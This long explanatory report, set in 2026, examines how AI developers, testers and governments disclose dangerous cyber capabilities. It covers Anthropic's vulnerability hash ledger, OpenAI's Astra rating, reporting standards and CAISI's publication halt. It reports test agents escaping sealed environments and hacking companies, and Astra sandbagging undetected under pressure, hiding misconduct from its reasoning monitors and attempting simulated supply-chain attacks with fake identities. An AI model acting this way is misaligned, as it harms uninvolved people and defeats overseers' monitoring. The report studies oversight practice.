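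Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) independently investigated part of the episode over six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems mostly happened after that period, so the public account of it comes mainly from OpenAI.

Other testers have had similar accidents. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic and Meta each found that their models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into companies. AISI, a government tester, also found agents taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests.

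### Making realistic tests less dangerous

The conditions that make a capability test informative also make an accident worse. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, given them a lot of computing power and set tasks at the limit of their ability. Much of the harm fell on people at a company that had not agreed to take part.

Testers have less reason to remove monitoring than any other safeguard. Refusals make a model's score misleadingly low, but a system that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person need not change the score. OpenAI had such monitors but was not running them on these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a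 model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

Testers could also confirm that each task has a solution, and let a model honestly report that it is stuck without penalty. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. But a model that has learned to stop early may give up on a hard task it could have solved, and testers would then underestimate its capability.

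Testers can make a test somewhat more realistic, without risking anyone else's systems, by running it on a copy of their own system. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, a defended cloud system. They found and fixed a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because people directed the work, the exercise is better evidence of what models can do for a skilled team than of what they would do alone.

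## What developers have disclosed about their models

Few outsiders can run tests like these on an unreleased model, so most of what the public knows about a new model's dangerous capabilities comes from its developer. Capability disclosure means telling others what a model can do, without necessarily releasing what someone would need to do it. The developer has to persuade people that the capability is real, but the most persuasive evidence, such as a working exploit, is often too dangerous to publish.

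### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any opening text in fluent prose. It published examples of the model's writing but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers considered this a wise precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and watching for misuse between releases. It released the full model in November.

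OpenAI assessed GPT-2 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues published in August 2019 and updated in November. They had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already released. They also reported that people found GPT-2's text fairly convincing and that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but they considered it too unreliable to use alone.

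The absence of misuse is hard to interpret. The model may have been harmless, the delay may have helped, or people who wanted fake text may have had other ways to get it. According to The Decoder, these alternatives were probably part of the reason. It also quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who said in 2019 that the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to be very useful, though it might set a precedent. For the next few years, developers mostly added safeguards, published a system card and released the model, rather than staging its release.

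### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not put the model on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never published a card for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven named organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others.

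In the card, Anthropic says it restricted the model because of its large increase in capabilities. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, did not require the restriction, according to a passage of the card quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Readers therefore could not check the decision against a published threshold and had to judge it by the evidence.

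Most of that evidence is in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put each program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected bugs, and, if it found one, wrote a report with a demonstration. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

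Carlini and colleagues say this turned up vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they say this figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They put the total for all thousand runs on OpenBSD at just under $20,000, which is the better guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

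Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of the findings in detail. More than 99% of them still lacked a fix from the suppliers, and a precise description of an unfixed bug would help attackers. For example, they did not name the browsers or the bugs involved in the browser exploits. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify, and published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld documents so that people could check those documents later.

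### How a hash makes a secret checkable

A hash function converts a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, while changing one character of the file gives a completely different one. Anthropic used a standard function called SHA-3, in a version that produces 224 bits, or 56 characters, for the April announcement and a 512-bit version for the public ledger that it opened in May. A check has five steps:

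1. Anthropic writes a file describing a vulnerability, or containing an exploit.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes only that.
3. Outsiders save a copy of the hash.
4. After the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the saved copy. If they match, Anthropic had exactly that file when it published the hash.

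The method depends on two properties of the function. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal the bug. Anthropic also can't feasibly prepare two different files with the same hash and decide later which one to show. With a 224-bit hash, finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, which is far beyond any existing computer. The secret is less safe if the file is very short. If it contained only a program's name, an outsider could hash the names of all well-known programs and look for a match, but a full technical report has too many possible wordings for that.

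According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each file in the ledger lists the affected project, the bug's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. Anthropic therefore can't quietly change a rating afterwards. If a security firm revises its rating, the page shows the new one beside the original.

A hash is evidence of almost nothing until Anthropic publishes the file behind it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". They promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to the supplier. On 17 July their post still showed only the hashes, but testing had begun at most about four and a half months earlier, so they had not yet broken that promise.

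A matching file doesn't prove that the model found the bug without expert help, since a person could have written the same report. It also doesn't prove that the bug is serious, though an outsider can use the steps in the file to reproduce it. Anthropic (2026) warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Only someone who saved the hash has independent evidence of when it existed.

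A developer could also abuse hashes by publishing many of them and revealing only the files that turned out well. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash from the ledger and marking the entries it withdraws. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the file, outsiders see only the hash and the date. They can't tell whether the finding was a false alarm, a bug someone else already knew about, or a report that Anthropic edited and entered again under a new hash.

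### Checking the ledger

By 2 November 2026 the Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, and the projects had fixed 629.

The 94.2% does not measure the models' accuracy, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample of the candidates. The confirmed findings also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the project is unlikely to fix. The firms never saw most of the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported directly to projects, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Anthropic considers the number of fixes more reliable but slow to grow, because fixes take time to write and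 release.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the ledger when the project was almost five months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard counted 421 fixed vulnerabilities, while the ledger listed 202. In 18 cases, the affected software project had fixed the bug before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck had found in an earlier check, in June, that the ledger did not include the only identified vulnerability in the April announcement, a bug in the FreeBSD operating system, but the ledger included it by November.

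Some of these problems probably arise because the list is still new and people update it in bulk. In November, three of Anthropic's totals fell because the company found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. Anthropic drew attention to this itself, which suggests that it was not concerned only with appearances.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings matters more for risk assessment. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues had reported a much more favourable figure in April, with their hired experts agreeing exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. From this they estimated that the remaining findings included more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

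Maintainers know better than a contractor which parts of their code an attacker can reach, though some may be reluctant to call a bug in their own software critical. If the maintainers' ratings are right and typical, there would be a little over half as many serious vulnerabilities as Claude's ratings imply, which is still thousands. The difference shows why a developer should publish ratings by people it doesn't pay.

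### GPT-6 Astra's rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its staff had decided the day before that they could not rule this out. OpenAI published the definition of the level and the precautions it was taking, such as isolated test environments and a pause on internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. It gave no test results, so readers could not judge whether the concern was justified.

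The announcement of 1 September, in which OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, had much more evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known bugs.
- OpenAI feared that the model had seen some of those bugs in training, so it built a private version with 20 serious bugs disclosed between June and August. Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used fewer tokens.
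- During that test, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit.
- In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several bugs in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

Astra scored 100% on the original test. On the private version, which uses newer bugs, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorised answers may explain part of the drop, but the newer bugs may also be harder. The perfect score alone is a poor guide to how the model does on unfamiliar bugs.

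OpenAI withheld the details of the two unknown vulnerabilities while it reported them to the maintainers, and did not name the browser or operating system that Astra had broken into. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well protected these targets were, though the Critical level depends on it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that attackers could use Astra to cause meaningful harm to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This gives some reason to question whether OpenAI's targets were fully hardened, though OpenAI and Irregular may have used "hardened" for different levels of protection.

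OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It plans to extend access to a wider group of defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported that neither OpenAI nor Google, which has a similar programme, had published the criteria for joining. Everyone else has a version of Astra with stricter safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

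The release documents also include unfavorable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to reveal its own misconduct there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI stressed that such results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, the finding suggests that one of the company's own safeguards is less reliable, and OpenAI disclosed it in a short summary that many people would read.

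Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares Astra's launch announcement with its system card. The announcement said that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of tests and Astra in none. It left out independent tests, described in the card, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but someone who read only the announcement would think Astra much better behaved than someone who also read the card would.

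### Results with and without safeguards

Astra's results on ExploitBench come from the version for Daybreak Blue, not the one most customers use. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should always report results both with and without safeguards.

Developers that test a model both with and without safeguards reason that each result is misleading without the other. If a developer tests only the public version, a low score may mean that the model can't do the task or that it refused to. This difference matters if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. If the developer tests only the version without safeguards, it won't learn whether the safeguards work. A weak model may also look safe even with poor safeguards, and the developer may then reuse them on a much stronger successor.

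Bowen and colleagues at the testing organisation FAR.AI tried this on four models, now long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions related to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

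| Model | Correct answers | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o would look the same if developers reported only knowledge, and o1 would look the same as Gemini if they reported only compliance. Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By these thresholds, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, and o1 was suitable for a hosted service as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure. The other two models might be safe even with broader access.

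They say that the thresholds are arbitrary. With a knowledge threshold of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would join o1 among the models that are safe only as long as they refuse harmful requests. There is also a large gap between answering chemistry questions and making a weapon, and the laboratory trial with novices showed a similar gap in biology. The exercise is an argument about how to report results, and these weaknesses do not undermine it.

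Bowen and colleagues reviewed what developers had published and found that only OpenAI's report on o1 gave results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported on versions of Claude with fewer refusals, Google had reported on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests of R1. Reporting has since improved. For example, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers both forms of their shared model.

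Alongside Astra's capability scores, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had ten independent jailbreaks of average quality, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, for Astra and more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real jailbreaks resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower. OpenAI also has classifiers and account checks that can stop a request the model itself would answer. Nobody can calculate the whole system's protection from the model's refusal rate, so a report should also include tests of the complete public service.

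### What a checkable report contains

A report with both kinds of result may still omit what readers need to check them. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what to include. It covers chemical and biological tests, but most of the list applies equally well to cyberattack tests.

STREAM first asks the developer to explain what harm the test is about and what score would increase or reduce its concern. The developer should describe the number and format of the tasks, show an example, and explain who or what graded the answers. It should also identify the model version and the safeguards that were active, and describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities in enough detail for readers to judge how hard they tried. It should report scores with the number of attempts, a measure of uncertainty, and a human baseline or a reason for not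 having one. The developer should then explain how the results led to its decision and what evidence would have changed that decision.

The best-known number in the Mythos Preview announcement shows why it is useful to know how many attempts a model made. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. They did not say in that passage how many attempts Mythos Preview had made. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile commentary, flyingpenguin found in the system card that there were 250 attempts, five at each of 50 categories of crash, so the success rate was 72.4%.

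That is still an enormous improvement on Opus 4.6. But the model tried each category five times, so the 181 successes do not represent 181 different vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues add in a footnote that the test ran without the browser's process sandbox, which normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker with one of these exploits would have needed another to do much damage to a real user. All of this was public, but newspapers quoted the number alone, and readers had to combine two documents and a footnote to understand it.

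By STREAM's criteria, the announcement does well on elicitation, because Carlini and colleagues describe the set-up, the prompts and the costs. It does worse on linking the evidence to the decision, because they explain why the capability worried them but do not say what result would have led Anthropic to release the model. In its September announcement, OpenAI identifies the version it tested and compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with human experts. OpenAI used a private version of ExploitBench, which is harder for a model to memorise but also makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat.

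The standard mainly helps readers notice what a developer has left out, such as the number of attempts, and ask why. A developer could still fill in the whole template for a badly designed test, so meeting every criterion would not make a result true. Some of the requested information, such as example tasks, may also be too sensitive to publish.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Until recently, developers could decide whether to publish any of this. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in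 January 2027.

| Rule | What the developer publishes | What goes only to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of its safety framework and of its report on each model, where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model report, including test results and random samples of the model's outputs; reports of serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | Safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of the risks from models it uses internally |
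| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports on its models, much as in California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

None of these rules requires developers to publish individual test results or the details recommended in STREAM. The public is entitled to summaries, which developers write themselves, and developers may remove sensitive material. In California, a developer that removes material must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the complete version for five years. Anthropic now links its system cards to the framework it wrote for the California law and to a redacted copy of its August 2026 Risk Report.

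The EU's AI Office, which oversees the largest models, gets much better evidence than the public does. Under the Code, a developer must give the Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, the developer can't choose the most impressive successes or the most reassuring refusals. The Office can also ask for more samples, so it can judge whether the examples in a system card are typical.

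The publication requirements in these rules largely don't apply to models that a developer keeps for its own use. California requires a developer to publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, and to provide confidential summaries before that. OpenAI's 7 August notice about a model it had not yet released therefore seems to have been voluntary. Giving Mythos Preview to about 50 outside organisations, however, probably counts as making it available even if the public can't buy it, so it would require a published report.

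SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. As worded, the ban would also cover a company that exaggerated its model's danger to make the model seem more powerful, although people usually think of it as a ban on false reassurance.

### Disclosure as marketing

Since GPT-2, critics have accused developers of withholding models for publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified but says the announcement "has elements of a publicity stunt". It argues that a company ahead of its competitors loses little by waiting and gains attention while it prepares a commercial product. Anthropic's partners were also due to become paying customers once their free credits ran out.

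The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Anthropic offered him access to Mythos Preview, but he never received it, and someone else ran the model on curl's code for him. The report listed five vulnerabilities, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was real. He concluded in a post quoted by bubbles.town that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He conceded that the model might be a little better than earlier tools, but not enough to make a significant difference.

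Stenberg's experience is a fair test of the claim that Mythos Preview finds serious bugs in any code it examines. Five findings are too few to support a general rate, since the true share of valid ones could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, yet *Policy Pulse* treats one valid finding in five as a sign that 80% of such reports are worthless. Reviewers had also examined curl's code unusually thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another curl maintainer enrolled the project in a scanning service run by Anthropic in the autumn, so the project's maintainers evidently think the reports are worth receiving.

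His test also didn't involve the skill that worried Anthropic most. Cheng and colleagues say a main reason for the restricted release was that the model could combine bugs into complete attacks, rather than that it could find them. The evidence for this ability is stronger, because other researchers can repeat the exploit tests in which Mythos Preview scored highest, and the UK's AISI found that it outperformed earlier models in a simulated network attack.

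The claim that Mythos Preview was unique is weaker. Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. A bug is easier to find once someone has announced it, but the result suggests that attackers could have done some of the same work without Mythos Preview. OpenAI was already preparing a similar model for limited release, according to *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026).

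Some of the promotion also went beyond the evidence. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human experts would struggle to find. Seven months later, outside firms had confirmed about 6,000, found by several Claude models combined, and maintainers were judging many of those they had assessed to be less than serious.

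These announcements can be marketing and still be largely true. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write but asked people to take the danger on trust, and the predicted harm did not appear. Anthropic has more evidence, because the maintainers of FreeBSD, OpenSSL and hundreds of other projects have fixed 629 of the bugs it reported and had no reason to help with its publicity. The fixes establish that the capability exists, but not how far ahead of other tools the model is or whether the restrictions were necessary.

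Schneier and Lie's main complaint was that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model reports a vulnerability in code that has none. If it raises many false alarms, an expert still has to sort through its output, so it is much less useful to an amateur attacker. The ledger gives the false-alarm rate only for the findings that Anthropic selected for review. As of November, no outside firm had examined the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic could have a firm check a random sample of 400 and estimate the rate for the rest to within about five percentage points, without revealing any bugs.

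## What evaluators and governments publish, and what they withhold

Government institutes and independent testers also measure what models can do, often using versions without safeguards, and they have to decide how much to publish. A report that a model can break out of a browser is much less useful to an attacker than the code for doing it. But the report can still show attackers which model to try and what to target, spread the method testers used to elicit the capability, or prompt a rival developer to catch up.

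### What a capability result can give away

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, recommend that developers report their test results to outsiders. They also warn that four kinds of material could help dangerous capabilities spread:

- Results can show that a new offensive technique works, which might persuade a government to invest in it. They repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.
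- Test datasets can double as training data for someone who wants a model to be good at the dangerous task.
- Elicitation techniques can help a malicious user get more out of a similar model.
- Models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous can do harm if they escape or if someone steals them.

How much a result reveals depends on what people already know. By late 2026, another benchmark score showing that models can write exploits reveals little, because people already know this and anyone with an account can test a publicly available model. The first evidence that an unreleased model could design a new kind of pathogen would reveal far more.

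Publishing elicitation techniques is probably the most practical worry. To give the detailed account of elicitation that STREAM calls for, a tester with scaffolding as effective as Naptime's would have to publish it, which would make it available to every attacker with access to the same model.

Publication can also affect other developers. Dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, so a company that sees a rival's results may learn that it has fallen behind and cut back on safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that before release, developers tell each other only when a model has passed certain thresholds, set high enough to avoid revealing much detail. They make an exception for unexpected alignment problems, which they suggest sharing promptly.

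Published tasks can also end up in training data. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a developer might train on them deliberately to pass an outside audit, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They advise evaluators to keep some tests private.

Evaluators can report an alarming result to a regulator in private, and they can give legislators a demonstration without revealing a method that anyone could repeat. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with scientific reporting, because other researchers need to know how the testers got a result in order to check it.

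### Publishing a benchmark in layers

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced these choices in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested how much less safely eight open-weight models behave under known jailbreaks. The benchmark measures a kind of flaw, not a capability, but it raises much the same question of what to release.

| Material | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
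|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and loss of safety under attack; results by type of harm and type of attack, pooled across all the models | Each model's own results by type of harm and type of attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| Grading | The stages, the scoring rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation and the measured error rates | The AI models that do the grading, their prompts and their decision thresholds |

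Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result. They judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from it, not the harm they expected. For each type of harm, they asked how severe and widespread it could be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, and whether attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information or by a lack of materials. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, the need for specialised knowledge is a real barrier to attackers, so the team expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results.

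MLCommons was equally careful with child sexual exploitation but reached a different conclusion. Child-safety experts said that separate results for each model would help organisations that respond to this abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in later versions.

For now, MLCommons withholds each model's detailed results for each type of harm because they aren't accurate enough. A member organisation proposed publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and the benchmark can't yet supply adequate ones. It starts with only 24 prompts for each type of harm, so if a model gave unsafe answers to 3 of them, its true rate of unsafe answers could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The AI grader also makes more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable, and a margin based on the number of prompts would not account for those mistakes.

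Withholding an unreliable number is reasonable, but it probably inconveniences buyers more than attackers. All eight models are open-weight, so a competent attacker can try known jailbreaks on each and find the weakest. A company choosing a model for its customers is less likely to have the time or skill to do this. Outside checking has also been limited so far, since the review that Maple and colleagues mention covered the attack code and was done by a member of MLCommons.

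### Telling defenders before the public

Information can also go to different people at different times. A proposal from June 2024 for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities adapts the practice that software companies use for vulnerabilities. It works in this order:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, gets evidence that a model has a capability that could threaten public safety or security.
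2. The finder reports it privately to a coordinator, a clearinghouse within the US government.
3. The coordinator passes the noteworthy reports to defenders. These are mainly working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency for its area of risk.
4. The defenders investigate further and prepare countermeasures, with help from AI companies and other firms.
5. The public learns of the capability after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

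For example, a developer might discover before release that its model is very good at breaking into a certain kind of system. The government and AI companies could then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In another of the proposal's examples, an improvement to an open-source biological design tool makes it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. A quick fix is unlikely in that case, so the government would track progress in the field and develop countermeasures gradually. Companies that rent out computing power could also help by tightening their security and keeping records.

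Under the proposal, NIST or an outside body would lead the development of a common language for sorting these reports. The preferred model is SSVC's decision tree rather than a severity score like CVSS. A decision tree suits capabilities better because the report's recipient usually can't remove the problem. A health agency told that a capability scored 8 out of 10 would still have to decide whether to stockpile a drug, warn laboratories or wait for more evidence. A single score would also put cyberattack and pathogen design skills on the same scale, although different agencies would respond to them in different ways. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which companies drafted later, uses numbered levels but covers only one field.

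The proposal's weakest point is its definition of a dual-use capability. Many of the experts interviewed for it said independently that existing definitions were too vague. Developers who fear liability might then report everything, making the important cases harder to find, while others might report nothing because they are unsure that the law would protect them. Delaying an announcement also gains less time if a competitor is about to release a model with the same skill, because the coordinator can't delay that release.

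### What the US government has adopted

The government has taken up parts of this plan, mostly on a voluntary basis. The proposal built on a reporting requirement for developers in a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department has since made CAISI, its AI testing centre, the industry's main contact in government. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which somewhat resembles the proposed working groups.

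Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also creates a clearinghouse led by the Treasury. AI companies and infrastructure operators will work with it voluntarily to find and patch software vulnerabilities, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also expands federal cybersecurity tools, including access to advanced AI models, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should benefit.

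That resembles the 2024 example in which defenders use a model's skill to repair their own systems. But the clearinghouse coordinates work on software flaws, while the proposed coordinator would receive reports about what models can do. A developer whose model had become good at designing pathogens would have no obvious reason to contact the clearinghouse.

The order deals with capabilities separately and in secret. It tells the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber skills of advanced models, according to a letter of 26 June that quotes it (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). These officials also set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The 2024 coordinator would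 have routinely passed noteworthy reports to defenders, so the order leaves much more to one official's discretion.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it. Without it, outsiders can't tell which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to object to a release.

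### The halt at CAISI

In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Budd cites. The report appeared on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. But CAISI was still testing leading models and doing research, according to two people familiar with its work cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

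CAISI had not been publishing most of its work before the halt either. In its May announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, also reports that number of completed evaluations. NIST's list of CAISI news from before the halt includes only a handful of model evaluations, among them two of DeepSeek's models and two joint tests with the UK institute. CAISI also published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025.

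Some of the remaining findings may have reached the public through developers' system cards, but recent cards show little sign of it. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AISI but none found by CAISI.

Publication has since resumed in part. On 23 July CAISI (2026) and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model.

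| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, vulnerabilities through which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | Not stated in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. The two institutes published these results seven days after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. This gave defenders a short warning before anyone could run the model privately, and attackers learned little they couldn't soon have found out themselves.

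The report doesn't show that CAISI is free to publish about American models. Its text gives the US results only as averages for an unnamed group. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gave separate scores for three named US models, but it too was about a Chinese model. It is unclear whether CAISI has published an assessment devoted to a US model since June.

In a letter of 13 August, three weeks after the Kimi K3 report, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why the government had blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also cited press reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyber capabilities, which is consistent with his complaint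 but weak evidence for it, because the two institutes described the work as preliminary and ran only a selection of tests.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. They typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual use. Scale, rather than the centre, published these general findings, but it kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them.

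### What the UK institute publishes

AISI regularly publishes results for named models, including American ones. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 gave the number of attempts and successes and the main ways the simulation was easier than a real attack. AISI has also compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, choosing them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. That comparison also drew on internal tests from 2025, so AISI evidently doesn't publish all its findings right away.

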